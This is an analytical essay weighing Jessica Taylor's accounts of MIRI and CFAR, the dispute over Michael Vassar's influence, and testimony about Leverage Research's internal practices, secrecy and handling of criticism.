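Taylor used a dilemma to try to connect the illness to her workplace. Either her problems at MIRI and CFAR were no worse than those professionals commonly experience, which would support Vassar's bleak view of professional life, or they were unusually severe, which would count against MIRI and CFAR. A critic objected that the problems might have come from outside work. Taylor answered that she had still experienced them at MIRI. Her answer preserves the logic of the dilemma, but it does not show that the workplace caused the illness, because a person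 can experience problems at work that the work did not cause.

Her claim that she "was coerced" into seeing herself as extremely powerful and dangerous is similarly ambiguous. Soares thought she had misread him and had felt pressured as a result, and another reader pointed out that being coerced is different from feeling coerced. Feeling coerced may be enough for the job to have made her ill, since a misunderstanding can be as stressful as a real threat. But what MIRI's managers actually said and did matters much more in judging whether they behaved badly.

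Neither answer would settle whether her claims about secrecy were true. Whether MIRI told its researchers not to ask about each other's projects is a separate question of fact, and Soares's partial confirmation of her account doesn't depend on any theory about Vassar. Vassar could have influenced how she interpreted the rule, which is a reason to trust her inferences about motives less than her memories of what people told her. MIRI could also have been as secretive as she said without the secrecy having made her ill.

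### How much influence can one person have?

People at MIRI and CFAR had worried about Vassar's influence before Taylor's illness. Taylor recalls Salamon complaining that he was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor thought the worry was that people would stop agreeing on who their leader was and lose motivation. Salamon said years later that her concern had been bias, because Vassar was selectively lowering people's opinions and not raising them.

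In the discussion of her first post, Taylor accused her critics of inconsistency because they thought it absurd that members of Leverage feared planting harmful "mental objects" in one another, yet believed Vassar could make people psychotic by talking to them. She argued that if people have little subtle influence over each other's minds, the case against Vassar fails, especially where he had barely met the person. But if such influence is strong, she argued, Leverage's fears were at least partly reasonable and the subject deserves investigation.

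Alexander conceded that this was "very awkward". He believed that adults can generally reason for themselves and choose their own company. But he thought that anyone who believes in cults or emotionally abusive relationships already accepts some exceptions, and that his claim about Vassar was closer to these than to Leverage's beliefs, though he could not prove it. He disliked conceding even this, because evangelicals could use the same reasoning to justify kidnapping and "deprogramming" a member who had become an atheist. He therefore denied that he was calling for anyone to isolate Vassar. When Taylor pressed him, he agreed that he was being somewhat inconsistent, but said he preferred that to making his views consistent too early and ending up wrong.

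One reader suggested that a very small number of people might be unusually harmful to others, in which case it would make sense to worry only about them. Taylor replied that some of those people might have been at Leverage, and that there must be some mechanism worth studying. But the mechanism may be ordinary. Someone can do serious damage by undermining a person's trust in their friends, or by recommending drugs to someone who is already unwell, and neither explanation requires believing in mental objects.

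Anyone who thinks a few months of talking with Vassar could have helped make Taylor ill can't rule out that two years of working at MIRI, for people who told her that the future of the world was at stake, did so too. Taylor argued that what people at MIRI said to her did harm, so she can't claim on principle that talking with Vassar was harmless.

The dispute about Vassar resumed in April 2026, when a LessWrong post accused him of drawing people in by being interesting and then putting intense psychological pressure on those who opposed him. The writer blamed him for several crises among people they knew, relying largely on their own judgement of what had caused each. A reader who had met him in 2025 replied that he had seemed neither very insightful nor manipulative. Another, who had lived with a woman also named in the post, said that hearing people call her a dangerous cult leader had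 not helped. This reader warned that once you believe someone can distort reality, even their silliest jokes can stick in your head.

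## Leverage Research, CFAR and the comparison with MIRI

Taylor's first post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, compared the two organizations with Leverage. When Curzi's account of Leverage appeared, Aella, a writer in the same circle, had commented that established rationalist communities had excellent norms against such things, and that trouble usually came from isolated subgroups with a strong leader. Taylor called this definitely false. She thought most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR at about the same time. She didn't want to focus on which was worse, but many readers did, and several current and former CFAR staff joined the argument.

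### Leverage 1.0

Geoff Anders was the main founder and executive director of Leverage Research. Leverage Research (2023) uses the name Leverage 1.0 for the project he led from January 2011 to June 2019. At its largest, the project had about 45 people across several organisations. The nonprofit ones cost $3.8 million in total. Members mostly chose their own research, and from 2015 the main subject was psychology. They hoped that people who learned enough about the mind could improve their own, and would then be better at learning more about it. They had considered working on AGI but ruled it out as too risky.

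One of Leverage's main techniques was "charting", in which a person reports their beliefs and goals and draws them as boxes joined by arrows. It came from Connection Theory, Anders's theory of belief and action. Members also used "debugging" to mean guided conversations intended to fix a person's mental habits. CFAR's staff used the same word.

From April 2012, Leverage restricted what members could share with outsiders. Leverage said it didn't know how powerful human self-improvement might become and worried that somebody would misuse the results, which resembles MIRI's reasoning. But Leverage says it relaxed its policy as it came to understand the risks, whereas MIRI became more secretive.

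*Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous post from September 2021, describes the rules in harsher terms. It says that members signed an agreement to publish almost nothing, and that one was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on unrelated topics. Perhaps half of the members lived in the building where they worked. The stated plan was to gain power and eventually take over the government of the United States or the world, for humanity's benefit. The writer had friends at Leverage but did not claim to have been a member, so the account is second-hand, though it came from several people.

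### Curzi's account and the replies

Curzi's account covers 2017 to 2019. She wrote that the plan for saving the world depended on "highly moldable young people self-transforming into Elon Musks". A supervisor she trusted told her privately that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, better than Kant. Trainers did deep psychological work with people they also lived with, made funding decisions about, or relied on for friendship. Members debugged those below them and "never their superiors".

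She gave several reasons for staying silent. She feared how people would respond, and Leverage had been so good at convincing her she was wrong that it took her "years to reclaim that self-trust". People leaving had signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the organisation. The experience had been very confusing, and former members usually discussed it only in secret. These reasons reinforce one another, because someone who doubts her own memory needs to hear what others remember, and the agreement discouraged that.

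Some of this has independent support. In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a critic who spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 confirmed the plan to turn members into figures like Musk and recalled people "working" about 80 hours a week. The critic had not come across the exit agreement or any talk of demons, but had left long before the period Curzi described.

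Leverage Research accepts that Curzi had negative experiences but disputes her account "on much of the substance and implication". It does not say which of her claims it considers wrong. It calls a December 2021 essay by Cathleen, its former head of operations, the most extensive and accurate account so far.

Cathleen defended Leverage's research in passages that Kaufman (2022) quotes in *Research Deprioritizing External Communication*. She wrote that what looked like "unproductive delusion" was deliberate, managed exploration, and that many members came away believing they had made groundbreaking discoveries. She also thought neighbouring groups had treated Leverage badly, for instance by not wanting it to hire people.

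Yet Cathleen's essay supports Curzi on the power of trainers. She wrote that colleagues she had supported turned against her for reasons she never learned, and that people hinted that her trainers had drawn negative conclusions about her "mental setup" but never said what they were. Leverage counts her among the members who had very negative experiences. Because she still believed in the project, her testimony on this point is hard to dismiss as hostility.

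Other members had a much better time. One anonymous former employee found the people kind and respectful of personal boundaries, and said the worst part was the hostility of outsiders, including hate mail. But this person also knew of at least two former employees who had very bad experiences. Leverage was large and decentralised enough for all of these accounts to be true.

### Limits on speech

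Taylor said nobody at MIRI pressed her to sign an exit agreement, which she saw as a clear difference from Leverage. Adam Scholl, a CFAR staff member, said that neither MIRI nor CFAR required staff to promise not to criticise them, and that in his experience CFAR's staff criticised it more often than they praised it. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2018 and ran its main workshops for about two of those years, also said nobody had tried to get him to sign anything. But Taylor did report informal pressure from executives not to reveal things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR.

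MIRI compares less favourably with Leverage on internal openness. Leverage says it wanted its researchers to collaborate openly, and from 2014 it kept a display of the current teams and their members on the wall of its main conference room. By Taylor's account, MIRI told researchers not to ask about each other's projects. Leverage became less open in early 2019, when several of its researchers stopped sharing some results with Anders or other teams.

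Leverage was probably worse for an employee who wanted to warn outsiders about a bad workplace, while MIRI may have been worse for one who wanted to know what a colleague was researching.

### Debugging across ranks

The anonymous fact post says that paid members of Leverage were expected to have debugging sessions with a trainer who was both their manager and their therapist. This is a bad combination even if the trainer is kind, because employees can't safely admit a weakness to the person assessing their work, and refusing may also look like a weakness.

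Taylor thought the same hierarchy existed around MIRI and CFAR. She wrote that Salamon did much of the debugging, and quoted a friend as saying that "every conversation with Anna turns into an Anna-debugging-you conversation". She had also heard that CFAR mixed debugging with discussions of staff conflicts that could end in somebody leaving.

A pseudonymous commenter, PhoenixFriend, made harsher claims about CFAR:

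- Junior staff could hardly avoid being debugged by the leadership, who could avoid it themselves.
- Staff had to attend sessions of "circling", a group practice in which people discuss their feelings towards each other, and this made it hard to keep one's mind private.
- Psychedelic use was common among the leaders and spread by imitation.
- Leaders used stories and myths to assign blame to employees.

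Eli Tyre, who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020, replied that several of the claims seemed flatly false and that many others badly distorted real events. CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 staff, so he found talk of a "rank and file" misleading. He had deep conversations with Salamon about once every four months. He could always decline them, and in some he did the debugging. He recalled her warning strongly against psychedelics. But he said that early on he had deferred to her too readily, and might have made big changes in his direction at her suggestion without really understanding why.

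Sabien's experience was more mixed. He had seen no culture of drug use, and the claim about blame and myths seemed outright false to him. He had rarely debugged junior colleagues, and only when they asked for help, but the complaint about debugging did not surprise him. The claim about circling was close to his experience. After new staff joined, he no longer felt safe being so open, and he boycotted the sessions for several months until CFAR told him attending was part of the job.

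The two replies make PhoenixFriend's account unreliable as a general description of CFAR, but they don't refute all of it. Sabien pointed out that he had held a fairly secure position, and that he and PhoenixFriend might have worked there at different times. The complaint about required circling is the best supported, because a named former manager confirmed it from experience.

Salamon's own testimony is more damaging. She at first wrote that Taylor's post spoke for her. Scholl later suggested that about three staff had done debugging that Salamon was now uncomfortable with, and that most staff had experienced nothing like it. She replied that he was understating how many people were affected and how bad it had sometimes been, but agreed that most staff, especially in recent years, had suffered little or none of this.

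In a separate comment she explained what she meant by calling CFAR corrupt. She had given different staff different stories about how their work would help save the world, watched how they reacted, and adjusted the stories. She did not say anything she believed was false, but she wrote, "I hoarded information to have more control of people". She did this so that they could not pull CFAR's plans in directions she couldn't predict. She added that nobody had embezzled money, and that CFAR was probably less corrupt than most nonprofits of its size and age.

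Salamon's admission was against her own interest, and she was better placed than anyone to know her motives. It doesn't confirm PhoenixFriend's particular stories, but it means that a colleague could have found Salamon considerate in every conversation, as Tyre did, and still have lacked information she had chosen to withhold.

### Unique importance and private life

Taylor's comparison works best for each group's belief in its own unique importance. According to the fact post, Leverage's members thought theirs was the only organisation with a plan that could work. Taylor recalled several people around MIRI saying there would have been no real chance of saving the world without Yudkowsky, and that MIRI could outpace everyone else because its researchers were "actually trying". A CFAR instructor told her the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, though Salamon later said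 that only some people had this plan and that CFAR usually accepted people who did not change. Tyre thought MIRI's story was more urgent than Leverage's because MIRI's staff expected AGI soon.

Taylor did not object to such beliefs in general. Anyone who does something very hard will be unusual, and she thought her own work was rare and important. She complained that a group can become insular and push people to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their abilities. Sabien's experience shows that people at CFAR could resist this. When a colleague said that Bay Area rationalists had a surprisingly large share of the world's capacity to get things done, perhaps 1 or 10 per cent, Sabien objected and they had a cordial argument.

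Work and private life overlapped at all three organizations, most of all at Leverage. Cathleen wrote that members had relied on Leverage for friends, livelihood, social acceptance and romantic prospects, so its collapse hurt them badly. Taylor also grew distant from old friends and family, but she did not have the absurdly overbooked calendar that Curzi described, and she said MIRI imposed less time pressure than Leverage. At CFAR, Sabien's outside friendships grew stronger, though he agreed that CFAR blurred the lines between workshops, parties and alumni gatherings.

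### Who was responsible?

Taylor thought it was easier to hold Leverage responsible for harm because people knew who belonged to it. CFAR, with its volunteers and workshop participants, had a less clear boundary. Scholl agreed that relations between managers and staff had often been less clear at CFAR than is typical. But Leverage's membership was clearer than its internal organization. It had shifting teams, several companies and, by its own account, a founder with little skill or experience in management.

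This difference weakens Taylor's conclusion that Leverage's more open discussion of strange beliefs had served its members better. She based it partly on knowing of no resulting hospitalisations or jail terms at Leverage, but she was comparing about 45 members with a much larger social circle. If one person in a hundred has a severe crisis over some period, a group of 45 will most likely have none or one, while a circle of 500 will have about five, even if both treat people equally well.

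Leverage's own history also weakens her argument. In 2018 its researchers began what they call intention research, broadly the study of how people's intentions affect one another. Leverage Research says this work deepened divisions and seemed to be harming some researchers, which led Anders to dissolve the project. Open discussion may be kinder than telling people they are crazy, but it did not make the research at Leverage safe.

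### How much worse was Leverage?

Tyre and Scholl were frustrated that Salamon had endorsed Taylor's post without saying that Leverage was worse. Salamon then replied with a comment that people often cite. She guessed that an ordinary American or LessWrong reader who could watch the lives of a random member of Leverage's psychology team in 2018–2019 and a random MIRI or CFAR staff member would be "at least 10x more horrified" by the Leverage member's life.

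The figure measures how horrified an imagined observer would be, and Salamon did not think it measured harm. In the same comment, she guessed that both CFAR and the average workplace did more than a tenth as much damage to most employees' basic capacities as Leverage had in those years. One reader found this extreme and unsupported, and said that normal workplaces were pretty much fine. Tyre withdrew his phrase "an order of magnitude worse" because it made no sense without a particular measure, and replaced it with "substantially worse". He still held that superiors at Leverage spent at least ten times as many hours debugging subordinates.

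The 2014 visitor, who had also visited MIRI, CFAR and several other groups, rated Leverage about 9 for distorting people's sense of reality and none of the others above about 7. All these numbers are impressions, but they are consistent, and Salamon had little reason to flatter CFAR after what she had admitted about it. Taylor may well have been right that the organisations shared a pattern, but readers who concluded that the harm was equal had little evidence for it.

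### How Leverage handled criticism

In 2012 a reader argued on LessWrong that the evidence for Leverage's Connection Theory was weak and conflicted with established psychology. Leverage removed its paper on the theory when it redesigned its website in 2013. When another critic examined the paper in 2014, an employee replied that it was obsolete. In June 2016 Cathleen asked the Internet Archive to exclude Leverage's site so that people would focus on the new content. This made it harder for outsiders to check Leverage's earlier claims.

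Leverage's critics often preferred to be anonymous. The writer of the September 2021 fact post asked a LessWrong moderator to vouch for them. They wrote the post because Anders was seeking money for new work and people didn't know the group's past. Leverage's history lists the post among several "reputational attacks" and attributes Leverage's conflict with rationalists mainly to competition for funding. The 2014 visitor had also criticised Leverage anonymously, in a 2018 post. Soon after commenting again in 2021, the visitor was told by email that Anders had speculated about who wrote the 2018 post. They then admitted writing it and complained that the email had made it harder to stay anonymous.

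Curzi's account drew a more substantial response. Leverage announced that it would publicly dissociate itself from the rationalist community, and it named Salamon, Tyre and two others as go-betweens people could contact. On 23 October 2021, ten days after Curzi published, Anders and Salamon held a public conversation, and a transcript appeared on LessWrong in November. Salamon was not a detached outsider, since she was also answering similar complaints about CFAR in October.

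Leverage also held an inquiry and published its report in April 2022. The report found that members' experiences had generally been positive, but that an estimated three to five of the roughly 45 members (7 to 11 per cent) had had very negative ones. The history cites the report for seven mistakes, including disdain for conventional wisdom, too much tolerance of conflict and too much reliance on psychological solutions. None of the seven headings mentions trainers' power over the people they trained, or the exit agreement. These omissions matter because Leverage was investigating itself, but most organisations of its size would not publish an estimate of harm at all.

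Leverage's largest correction had come earlier, when Anders ended the group. A former member told Taylor that he deserved credit for doing so once he realized he had taken on more than he could handle. People received a month's notice, and some received a little money to cover the transition. The smaller institute that followed adopted standard management practices and clearer limits on work, and began publishing case studies in the history of science. In 2021 it capped most donations at $10,000 a year from individuals and $50,000 from organisations, so that it would not grow faster than public understanding of its work. It made an exception for the Thiel Foundation, which was giving $135,000 a year.

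### How CFAR handled criticism

CFAR had to explain a serious failure in 2018, when it emerged that a man who had worked for it as a volunteer and contractor had abused people. Scholl said he and Salamon spent hundreds of hours on the case, and tried so hard not to protect CFAR's reputation that their account made CFAR look more culpable than it was. A critic accepted that this final account was candid but pointed out that it came six months after CFAR's first statement, which had left out things CFAR must already have known. The critic wanted to know exactly what CFAR had changed, and suggested a third party review it.

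Sabien's part in this case shows how people can fail to pass on a warning even when nobody forbids it. He came to think that the man had been careful never to misbehave badly in front of him. Others had seen the misbehaviour but didn't tell Sabien because they assumed he already knew.

In 2021 CFAR held an event called "Speaking for the Dead", at which current and former staff tried to say what had happened at the organization, especially anything people had tried to keep hidden. Salamon found it healing. Sabien declined his invitation because he could not believe that he was welcome or would be safe, and at least one other former staff member also stayed away. Such an event is likely to miss the worst grievances if the people who hold them don't attend.

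Salamon also described changes at CFAR. Staff and trained instructors could use its money and venue for their own projects, and more of them worked by the hour, so that nobody had to fill time with vaguely CFAR-like activity. CFAR was taking more care that no one, including her, spoke for the others or drew them into a story they had to pretend to believe. These changes address the behaviour she had admitted to, but in October 2021 the main evidence that they worked was her own description.

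### Kaufman's attempt to clear a post with Leverage

Jeff Kaufman, who had known several of Leverage's founders in Boston, drafted a critical post in December 2021 after reading Cathleen's essay. He had read the Connection Theory paper and four research reports that Anders had since published, and found nothing in them that matched the discoveries she described. He thought Leverage had most likely made no discoveries on that scale. In his view, Leverage had stopped treating publication as a source of useful feedback and had come to believe that outsiders lacked the background to judge its work, so it could not tell whether its findings were new or valuable. Kaufman added that poor feedback was also part of why he had been pessimistic about AI safety research around 2015, when Taylor joined MIRI.

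Kaufman thinks it is good practice to show an organisation a critical post before publishing it, so he sent Leverage the draft. Its staff pointed out errors, omissions and bad phrasing, and he gratefully fixed them. But the emails grew to more than 10,000 words over three weeks, and he ran out of time and motivation. He found the draft again the following autumn and published it in October 2022, though Leverage still disagreed with its conclusion. Nobody had tried to suppress the post, but the effort of a thorough exchange kept it private for most of a year, and a less patient critic might never have gone back to it.

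While discussing the draft, Kaufman and Anders made a bet. If, by 1 October 2032, a Leverage paper based mainly on its pre-2019 research has at least 100 citations from people who have never worked for Leverage, Kaufman will give $100 to a charity Anders chooses. Otherwise, Anders will give $100 to a charity Kaufman chooses.
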